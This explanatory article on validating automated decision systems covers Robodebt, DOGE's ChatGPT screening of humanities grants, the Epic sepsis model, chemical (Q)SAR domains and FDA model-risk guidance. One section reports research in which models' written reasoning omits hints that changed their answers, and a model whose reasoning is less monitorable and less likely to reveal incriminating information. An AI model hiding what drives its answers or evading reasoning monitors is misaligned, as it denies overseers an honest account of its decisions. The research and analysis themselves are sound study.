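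The rule assumes that the score is a real probability, meaning that about 80 of every 100 cases scored at 0.8 are overpayments. Many products' scores only rank cases. The rule also assumes that costs are similar across cases, but losing $2,800 hurts a claimant without savings far more than one who has found a good job. Finally, it compares only two actions, but a letter to the employer may be better than either.

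A fixed procedure involves the same choice. The wage-match program flags anyone whose average reaches $300, without estimating a probability. Whoever wrote that rule decided how many innocent claimants the office would pursue, without having to state that number.

### Robodebt

Australia made a version of the benefits office's mistake for more than four years. Its Department of Human Services proposed what became known as Robodebt, and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015. The report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes a system that relied heavily on "income averaging" to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

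Averaging spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. The scheme then compared this average with the income the person had reported while on benefits. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains that the scheme based the debt on the difference. A hypothetical student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work, claims benefits for the other thirteen fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her A$13,000 for the year averages A$500 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat her as having hidden A$500 in every fortnight she claimed benefits.

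As at the benefits office, the false assumption is that earnings are steady. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, this assumption fails for people with irregular hours, and particularly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The article also describes averaging as inconsistent with social security policy since the 1980s.

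The government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019, despite years of warnings. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who later analysed the data for the Royal Commission, warned about averaging in 2017. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews benefit decisions, struck down the use of averaging in many cases while the scheme continued.

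By then the robodebt scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Some of those people may have owed something on a proper calculation, but the scheme had no way to identify them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. It found that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". One of her 57 recommendations was for a body with power to monitor automated decision-making, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt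 scheme*.

Robodebt gives the Validity Case only limited support. The second and third questions would have quickly exposed the false assumption, but tribunal members had already done so repeatedly in rulings that the government could read. They could set aside individual debts but could not stop the system from raising more. The only part of the proposal that might have helped is the requirement to name somebody who can suspend the system, provided that person had been willing to do it.

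### A yes-or-no question about an undefined term

Robodebt's assumption was precise enough to refute, but in March 2025 DOGE staff used a language model to apply a criterion that nobody had defined for the model.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, had rated its grants for links to topics singled out in presidential orders, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox of DOGE took grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable" and pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, by federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026), quotes his prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin its answer with yes or no and give a reason, all in under 120 characters.

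The government admitted that Fox had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. There was therefore no defined concept that the output could validly measure. The words "at all" in the prompt also made the faintest connection to DEI enough for a yes. That threshold makes sense only if wrongly flagging a grant does almost no harm.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Its explanation summarised the project without mentioning diversity and ended with the tag "#DEI". It also answered yes for a project using special imaging to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, because the texts would give insight into Jewish thought. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh had not read the grant applications.

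Nobody had told Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, that ChatGPT wrote the reasons, but on 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant where the reason showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Their lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 from the Biden years remained.

ChatGPT did not select all of those grants. Fox also ran keyword searches and used the NEH's own ratings, and another NEH official testified that DOGE later targeted any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. The termination letters gave other reasons, including a change in funding priorities and failure to comply with the grant's terms. The government's first official record for the court had 27 documents, none of which mentioned the selection criteria or the use of AI. That information came out after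 the judge ordered a fuller record, which added about 3,700 documents.

In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. A better definition of DEI would not have fixed those defects. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, and WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) quotes her reply that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". The case is now before a federal appeals court, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

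### Can a model report its own assumptions?

ChatGPT gave a reason for each answer, and McDonald could spot the bad reasons by reading them. An office could go further and ask a language model to list everything its recommendation relied on, but this works only if the reasons are *faithful*, meaning they report the factors that actually influenced the answer. A convincing reason that had no influence on the answer would be much harder to spot than the one about plastics.

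Researchers test this by planting a hint:

1. They give a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They then check whether the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, acknowledges the hint.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests with six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports those results and extends the test to twelve models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the twelve models, and a model's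 family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the model, and also on the hint. Across Young's models, acknowledgment fell to 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with somebody. This matters when an office's files contain other people's opinions. If a colleague has written "probable overpayment" in the margin, a model may follow the note but justify its finding entirely from the wage return.

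If the supplier hides the reasoning or shows only a summary of it, the officer may also be left with the final answer, which can be the less revealing part of the output. In a keyword count, Young found that 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) treats this gap as a sign that models omit from their answers much of what they wrote while reasoning.

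*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes these tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It also warns that a word search can mislead in the other direction, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. The results also depend on how cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. And because a multiple-choice question with a planted hint is very different from a benefits file, the exact percentages will not transfer to an office. The tests do establish that a model can write a reason that looks complete but omits what changed its answer.

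The difficulty remains in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is less *monitorable* than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This means that people and programs that read the reasoning are less able to detect what the model is doing. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

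OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But OpenAI also says that methods beyond reading the model's reasoning are needed. A benefits office therefore has reason not to treat the model's account of itself as a record of its assumptions, even though it has no reason to expect sabotage.

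An office can borrow the researchers' method instead. It runs the woman's file several times with the colleague's note and several times without it, to allow for random variation. If the finding consistently changes when the note is removed, the note influenced it, regardless of the written reasons. The same comparison works for a claimant's name, the order of the documents or a vendor's standing instruction. It finds only the influences somebody thought to test, so a person who knows how claimants actually work still has to decide what to test.

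## For which people and tasks has the system been validated?

Suppose the supplier of the wage-match program advertises it as 95% accurate. Before applying that figure to the woman's flag, the officer needs to know whose files the supplier used, what it counted as a right answer, and which offices and years the files came from. The program's validation applies only to certain people, tasks, settings and periods. If any of these changes, the accuracy can change too, even if the code doesn't.

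*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, cites an emergency triage system that was right for 78.5% of adults but only 67.1% of children. When a system is used can matter as much as whom it is used on. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, rose across those hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, although they had fewer patients. Michigan Medicine's own nurses reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable".

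### Why the same flag means less when cases are rare

Two figures describe a flagging program better than "accuracy" does. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and *specificity* is the share of other people it does not flag. Suppose the wage-match program has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and two offices each run it on 1,000 claimants.

| | Office where one claimant in five was overpaid | Office where one in fifty was overpaid |
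|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claimants | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags (80% of them) | 160 | 16 |
| Claimants who owe nothing | 800 | 980 |
| Wrong flags (5% of them) | 40 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 160 of 200, or 80% | 16 of 65, or about 25% |

The program is identical in both offices. In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and π the share of people who are real cases, then

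share of flags that are correct = *s*π / (*s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π))

Statisticians call this share the *positive predictive value*. The officer needs this figure, and a supplier can't calculate it without knowing how common overpayments are in her office.

Overall accuracy is higher in the second office (almost 95%) than in the first (92%), even though the flags there are less reliable and three in four are wrong. A program that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate in the second office.

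An agency can make this mistake even if the supplier was careful. Most of the old files with known answers are ones that investigators opened because something looked suspicious, so overpayments are common among them. If the agency tests the program on those files and then runs it on every claimant, it will expect the results in the first column of the table but get those in the second.

The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one office to the next. Often they don't.

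### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis damages the organs and can kill quickly, but early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to detect it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The study compared the model's scores, which it had produced every 15 minutes, with a definition of sepsis based on federal surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes.

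The researchers summarised performance with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

At the cut-off studied, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. The patients who most needed an alert were those with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, and the model flagged only 183 of them, equal to 7% of all sepsis cases.

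Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, although the cut-off was within the range Epic recommended. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides had defined sepsis differently, and he did not accuse Epic of a miscalculation. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Epic had therefore measured something close to which patients doctors would treat for sepsis. The Michigan team tested the task that hospitals buy the model for, which is finding patients whose sepsis doctors might not have noticed yet.

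Those results no longer describe the version many hospitals use, because Epic released a rebuilt one in 2022 that a hospital can tune to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. According to Epic, by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

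Three hospitals near Boston tested the second version without tuning it. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed the same 31,951 stays in two ways and got very different results.

| Study | Version and setting | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First version, Michigan | 0.63 | 12% |
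| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second version, tuned, four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, counted per stay | Second version, untuned, Boston area | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, counted per prediction | The same | 0.62 | 4% |

The last two rows differ because they define the task differently. For the per-stay count, the researchers used each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. This leaves out false alarms that a septic patient set off days earlier. For the per-prediction count, they checked at each hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse wants to know when an alert appears. The nurse would see six false alerts for every true one by the per-stay count and 24 by the per-prediction count.

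The four-system study also counted per prediction and found a much higher AUC, 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours. Tuning and the Boston study's hour-by-hour averaging may each explain part of the difference. Even so, staff at the four systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next twelve hours.

Of the numbers in these studies, the cut-off score transfers least well between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to act on scores of 14 and above, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to act only on scores of 37 and above. A hospital that copied Emory's setting because Emory had good results might miss most of its own patients with sepsis. The second version also performed worse at the two sites made up only of a large specialist hospital, where sepsis tended to develop later and in more complicated patients. The evaluation excluded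 up to 30% of a site's sepsis cases because they began within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores at that point.

### A domain check that a program can run

Chemical regulators have done more than hospitals to make checking these limits routine. They receive predictions from (quantitative) structure–activity relationship, or (Q)SAR, models. These computer programs use a substance's chemical structure to predict its effects, such as whether it will poison fish or cause mutations.

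In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, agreed on five principles for judging such models, and each principle has an equivalent at the benefits office.

| A (Q)SAR model should have | At the benefits office |
|---|---|
| A defined endpoint | "Earned $300 or more in a week she claimed", not "suspicious" |
| An unambiguous algorithm | The written rule that spreads wages over thirteen weeks |
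| A defined domain of applicability | Claimants with one employer who worked the whole quarter |
| Measures of fit, robustness and predictive power | Error rates on files that the designers had not used |
| A mechanistic interpretation, if possible | A reason why the total should reveal weekly earnings |

These principles concern the model. The OECD's 2023 *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* adds checks on each prediction. The assessor has to confirm that the inputs were correct, that the substance lies within the model's domain, that the prediction is reliable and that the result suits the regulatory purpose. The framework thus separates approving a system from accepting one of its outputs, and provides a checklist for each.

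Under the EU's REACH regulation, a company may submit a (Q)SAR result in place of a laboratory test only if, among other conditions, the substance falls within the model's domain. If it doesn't, the company needs other evidence, which may mean doing the test.

For models that add up weighted inputs, a common way to check the domain is to calculate the *leverage* of the new case, which measures how far it lies from the data used to build the model:

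*h* = **x**ᵀ(**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹**x**

Here **X** is a table with one row for each training case, one column for each input, and a column of ones for the intercept (the model's constant term). The vector **x** holds the same entries for the new case. If the model has *p* coefficients, including the intercept, and *n* training cases, the leverages of the training cases add up to *p* and average *p*/*n*. The usual warning level is three times that average, 3*p*/*n*.

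With a single input, the formula reduces to

*h* = 1/*n* + (distance from the mean)² / (sum of the training cases' squared distances from the mean)

Suppose a model with one input is built on 20 chemicals, and the squared distances of their input values from the mean sum to 100. A new chemical lies 6 units from the mean, so its leverage is 1/20 + 36/100 = 0.41. The model has two coefficients, so the warning level is 3 × 2/20 = 0.30. Because the leverage exceeds this level, the program flags the prediction as an extrapolation, as it would for any chemical more than 5 units from the mean.

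A clerk could run this check at no cost, but it can fail in several ways. Suppose ten of the 20 chemicals lay about 2.24 units below the mean and the other ten the same distance above it. The squared distances would still sum to 100, and a new chemical exactly at the mean would get the lowest possible leverage, 0.05, even though the model had not been trained on anything like it.

Leverage also leaves out any information the model does not use. The woman's file would pass because a quarterly wage total of $5,200 is ordinary and her start date would not enter the calculation. Leverage is calculated from inputs alone, so it cannot show whether similar inputs now lead to different outcomes than they did in the training data. It is also specific to linear models. The second Epic model combines many decision trees and needs another measure, such as the distance to the most similar past patients.

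A flagged prediction may still be correct. If the straight line continues beyond the data, the model will predict accurately at 6 units, and a regulator who rejects its prediction will be asking for an unnecessary test, possibly on animals. The threshold of three times the average is a convention and doesn't take unnecessary tests into account.

### Crater and the loss of Columbia

An institution can also ignore a documented domain limit. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers from NASA and its contractors estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which predicted how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles.

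NASA had normally used the Crater model for small debris such as bits of ice. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August 2003 report, the foam projectiles in the tests behind the model had a volume of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated that the piece that hit Columbia measured 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the volume of the largest test projectile. The board later estimated that it was about 400 times as large.

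Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this alarming result because Crater had overestimated damage in earlier tests and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. But those tests had used small projectiles, so nobody knew whether Crater would also overestimate the damage from a piece of foam the size of a suitcase, or by how much.

The engineers did disclose the limit. On 24 January they presented their analysis to a manager. One slide had a heading about the "conservatism" of the test data, meaning that the model erred on the safe side. Its last lines read that the "flight condition is significantly outside of test database" and gave the two volumes, 1,920 and 3. The manager then summarised the analysis orally for the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. He described possible tile damage but no burn-through, and the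 team treated the strike as no threat to the crew's safety. The board criticised how the engineers' uncertainty was lost between the two meetings, and it printed an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, of how the slide had obscured the warning.

Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

Even an accurate tile model would have missed the fatal damage, because the foam had hit the carbon panels of the wing's leading edge, and Crater modelled only tiles. The engineers assessed the panels separately, by extrapolating from ice impacts. Months later, investigators fired a piece of foam at such a panel and knocked a hole in it about 16 inches across. Still, if any analysis outside the test data had automatically been treated as no result, the managers would have had no reassuring analysis to rely on, and the engineers would have had a stronger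 case for the photographs of the wing that they requested but never got. NASA later wrote a standard for models and simulations that requires analysts to report such limits to decision makers.

### Testing on the institution's own cases

Most institutions can find out whether their cases fall within a system's domain by testing the system on them, which is called *local validation*. The cleanest way is silent running, in which the system scores live cases but the people handling them don't see the scores. The Boston hospitals tested the sepsis model this way.

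Silent testing matters because an alert can prompt the actions that are later counted as evidence that it was right. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, and a doctor who sees an alert is more likely to do both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their 2026 figures, though sepsis rates at the four systems did not change noticeably after the switch. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

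The benefits office could run its program silently for one quarter and then ask employers for the weekly wages in a random sample of files. The sample has to include people whom the program did not flag. Otherwise the office will learn how many flags are wrong but not how many overpayments the program missed.

An average over the whole sample can still hide a group for whom the program works badly. At the Boston hospitals, the same cut-off had these effects at different ages:

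| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 54 | 445 | 550 |
| Share of sepsis cases flagged | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| Share of other stays flagged | 1% | 9% | 32% |

The model rarely raised alerts for young patients, and it missed about two thirds of the young patients who had sepsis. Among the oldest patients, it raised alerts for nearly a third of those without sepsis. A hospital with mostly older patients would therefore see far more false alarms than the overall specificity of 88% suggests. Tuttle and colleagues found that the model performed similarly for men and women and across racial groups.

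The test covered nearly 32,000 stays, but sepsis occurred in only 54 of those in the youngest group, too few to estimate precisely how often the model flags it in these patients. The model flagged 19 of the 54. By a standard calculation, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%.

A test that finds no errors can only put an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose the office checks *n* flags and every one is correct. If the true error rate were *r*, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 correct flags, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If only 30 of those flags concerned people who had started a job mid-quarter, the limit for people like the woman is about 10%. The rule works only if the checked flags are a random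 sample of the flags the office will receive, which a supplier's demonstration files are not.

Small institutions can take years to collect enough cases. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 3.3% would see about 33 cases a year and need three years to collect 100, and Epic might release another version in that time. Strictly requiring local proof would deny that hospital a tool that may well help its patients. Pooling results with similar hospitals is a compromise, but the sepsis studies suggest that it is difficult to judge which hospitals are similar.

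### How many hospitals do it?

American hospitals answer a yearly survey on their information technology. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals (count from the University of Minnesota). About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data (reported by MedTech Dive, a trade publication), and 44% had tested them for bias.

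A brief from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, found that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The share testing for bias rose from 44% to 57%. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports lower figures from the same 2024 survey, 65.6% for accuracy and 52.9% for bias, probably because it also counted hospitals whose models run outside the health record. It found that 46.7% of hospitals tested most or all of their models for accuracy and bias and also monitored them after introduction.

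The share of hospitals testing for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among those that belong to a larger system but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

Even these figures are probably too high. The survey question covers tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small community hospital can truthfully answer yes if only a university hospital in the same group ran a test. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and 15% of those with models didn't know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy. The survey also doesn't cover what the tests found or whether any hospital rejected a model because of them.

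Smaller and newer surveys suggest that "validation" covers many different activities. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 health-system leaders in May and June 2026. Among organisations using outside suppliers' tools, 92% said they evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment. Some interviewees took "validation" to mean that a tool fitted into the working day, and others took it to mean that somebody had measured the tool's accuracy and bias over time.

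### What can "validated" mean for a language model?

Hospitals use large language models for many tasks, whereas a sepsis model does only one. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share a year earlier. Hospitals used it to write notes from recorded consultations (73% of hospitals), suggest billing codes (45%), draft discharge summaries (34%) and prepare requests for insurers' approval (30%).

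One model could do all four jobs, but a hospital that tested it on one would learn little about how well it does the others. Omitting an allergy is a serious error in a discharge summary but may not matter for a billing code. A published benchmark resembles the hospital's work even less. Exam-style questions usually contain every fact needed for the answer and have one correct option, unlike the woman's file.

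Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to set explicit limits on what they use a language model for, and Shintani proposes a place to record them: a "validity-domain statement", with a rule for what happens when the work fails or falls outside it. He had education and research in mind and offers worked examples rather than a trial, but the benefits office could use the same two elements. Its statement might read:

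- **Covered:** draft findings on wage overpayments, for claimants with one employer, from English-language files of up to 20 pages that include weekly wages.
- **Tested:** 300 files from the past year, with a named model version and a saved prompt.
- **Otherwise:** the program produces no draft, and the file goes to an officer.

A simple program can enforce most of this by checking the length, the language and the presence of a weekly wage record before the file reaches the model. A length limit would have stopped the VA's contract script, which passed on only the first 10,000 characters. Free text has no measure as neat as leverage. Software can measure how similar two documents are, but the files of a woman who worked all quarter and one who started in week nine might differ by a single date.

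New versions cause the most trouble in practice. Black Book Research, a market-research firm, surveyed 230 health-care managers and reports in a press release, *Healthcare Machine Learning Hits Production Scale as Governance Falls Behind* (2026), that 32% of organisations revalidate after every major version change. Only 22% could keep a supplier's previous model if the new one performed worse. The release does not explain how the firm chose its respondents, so the percentages are rough at best.

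If officers have already marked the old version's findings on the 300 test files, the office can revalidate a new version by running it on the same files and comparing the findings. Suppose the two versions differ on 12 files. Officers then need to judge only those 12 and can carry over their marks for the findings in the other 288. The written reasons may have changed even where the finding has not, so somebody should also read a sample of the reasons for those 288 files. The office also has to add recent files from time to time so that it tests new versions on current claimants.

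Even this isn't feasible for rare tasks. An office that sees five cases a year involving foreign pensions would need 60 years to gather 300. It could still use the model to find where the file mentions the pension, since the officer can read the passage herself and loses a minute if the model is wrong.

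## How much evidence is enough for the decision at stake?

The benefits office can let a barely tested language model look for a foreign pension in a file because the officer reads the passage it finds. The office would need far better evidence before letting the model's answer alone decide whether a claimant qualifies. An institution should demand more evidence the more the output influences the decision and the worse a wrong decision would be, and these two uses differ in both respects.

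Drug regulators call these *model influence* and *decision consequence*, and combine them into *model risk*. Despite the name, model risk depends on how an institution uses the software. The wage-match program's model risk is low when a flag leads to a letter, and much higher when a flag leads straight to recovering $2,800.

Model risk determines how much testing must support a score, which is a separate matter from the cut-off for acting on it. If the supplier tested the program on only ten files, nobody knows whether a score of 0.9 means nine chances in ten.

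### The FDA's seven steps

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, proposed a procedure based on this principle. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, applies when drug companies and other "sponsors" use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

One of its two invented examples concerns Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants a model to identify the participants at low risk, so that they can go home. The seven steps are:

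1. **Define the question.** Which participants are at low enough risk to do without monitoring in hospital?
2. **Define the context of use**, meaning the part the model plays in answering that question. The model sorts participants by their characteristics and laboratory results at the start of the trial, and nothing else determines who goes home.
3. **Assess the model risk.** Influence is high because the model alone decides. Consequence is high because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly. The model risk is therefore high.
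4. **Plan how to establish the model's credibility** for this use.
5. **Carry out the plan**, preferably after discussing it with the FDA.
6. **Report the results**, including any departures from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is adequate** for this use.

The FDA follows the example only as far as step 3, because the right tests depend on the drug programme. For step 4 it gives a general list. The sponsor describes the model, the data used to build it and how people labelled those data. The test data must be independent, for instance from a different clinical trial, and every performance estimate needs a confidence interval. If a person acts on the output, the sponsor should test the person and the model together. The FDA may ask for very little of this when the risk is low, and for more than the full list when the risk is high.

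The draft sets no pass mark, so the sponsor has to propose one. Suppose the sponsor and the FDA agree that no more than one in 1,000 participants sent home may have the reaction. By the rule of three, the sponsor would need about 3,000 test participants whom the model labelled low risk, none of whom had the reaction. Early drug trials often enrol far fewer people, so the sponsor might not be able to justify this use even if the model were excellent.

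### Two FDA ratings and one for the wage flag

The FDA's other example is Drug B, an injectable medicine sold in vials that hold several doses. The manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images. The table shows how the FDA rates both examples and adds a rating for the fictional benefits office.

| | Drug A | Drug B | The $2,800 flag, used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
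| Question | Who can safely go home after a dose? | Do the vials hold the right volume? | Did she earn $300 or more in each week she claimed? |
| What the model does | Sorts participants by risk | Looks for wrong fill levels | Spreads a quarter's wages over thirteen weeks |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from every batch | None |
| Influence | High | Low | High |
| Consequence | High | High | High |
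| Model risk | High | Medium | High |

The rating for Drug B depends on the sample, whose size the FDA does not give. Suppose staff measure 50 vials from a batch of 10,000 in which 20 are underfilled. The chance that they miss all 20 is about 0.998⁵⁰, or 90%. If 2,000 vials were underfilled, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a machine that has slipped out of adjustment, but the AI system is nearly the only check for a few scattered faults. A reviewer worried about scattered faults could reasonably rate the model's influence as high, which would make the model risk high.

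### What a sponsor can do when the evidence falls short

If either the sponsor or the FDA finds at step 7 that the model's credibility is insufficient for its risk, the draft lists five possible outcomes. For Drug A they might look like this:

- **Reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence.** A doctor also examines each participant before discharge.
- **Test more rigorously or add development data.** The sponsor brings in records from further trials.
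- **Add controls that reduce the risk.** Participants who go home wear a monitor and stay close to the hospital.
- **Change the modelling approach.** The sponsor builds a different kind of model and tests that.
- **Reject or revise the context of use.** The sponsor gives up the plan, and everyone stays in hospital for 24 hours.

The last outcome rejects only one use of the model. The sponsor could still use its predictions to decide which participants get the beds nearest the nurses, since everyone would remain under observation.

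Adding a doctor can greatly reduce the evidence that the model needs. Let *m* be the share of participants labelled low risk who would have the reaction, and *d* the share of those whom the doctor catches. The share of the labelled group who go home and have the reaction is then

*m* × (1 − *d*)

If the doctor catches 90% of them, *m* can be as high as 1% and the result still meets the limit of one in 1,000. The sponsor then needs about 300 test participants without a reaction instead of 3,000. But a doctor who sees "low risk" on the screen may examine the participant less carefully. If she catches only half, *m* has to be below 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 participants. The FDA therefore wants the doctor and the model tested together. Such tests are difficult here because the reaction is rare, so the doctor has few chances to catch it.

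### The guidance is still a draft

The FDA had not finalized the guidance by 20 October 2026. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* lists it as pending, and FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which covers new drug guidance from 12 January to 20 October, does not include a final version. Even a final version would not be binding, since sponsors could use another approach that satisfied the law.

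Leadership changes at the FDA make the timing harder to predict. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that Commissioner Marty Makary, a strong supporter of AI, has left, and so has the agency's chief AI officer. The acting commissioner still calls AI a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, said it was unclear who now leads and governs the agency-wide work.

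On 14 January 2026 the FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, released ten joint principles. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) calls for a clear context of use, validation in proportion to the model risk, and tests of the complete system, including how people interact with it. The principles give no method for rating risk and no guidance on what to do when evidence is missing, so they are much less useful than the draft to someone who has to reject a model.

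The FDA's device centre has proposed a similar pair of ratings for medical devices that use generative AI. According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, one rating in the centre's August discussion paper covers how independently a device acts, from offering information to taking clinical action by itself. The other covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The paper asks for comments and sets no requirements.

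### The engineering standards behind it

The FDA credits the ideas in its first three steps to ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for computer models of medical devices. "V&V" stands for *verification*, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and *validation*, which checks that the results match reality. Under V&V 40, engineers set a goal for each part of the evidence, such as how closely the test conditions resemble the intended use, and set more demanding goals when model risk is higher.

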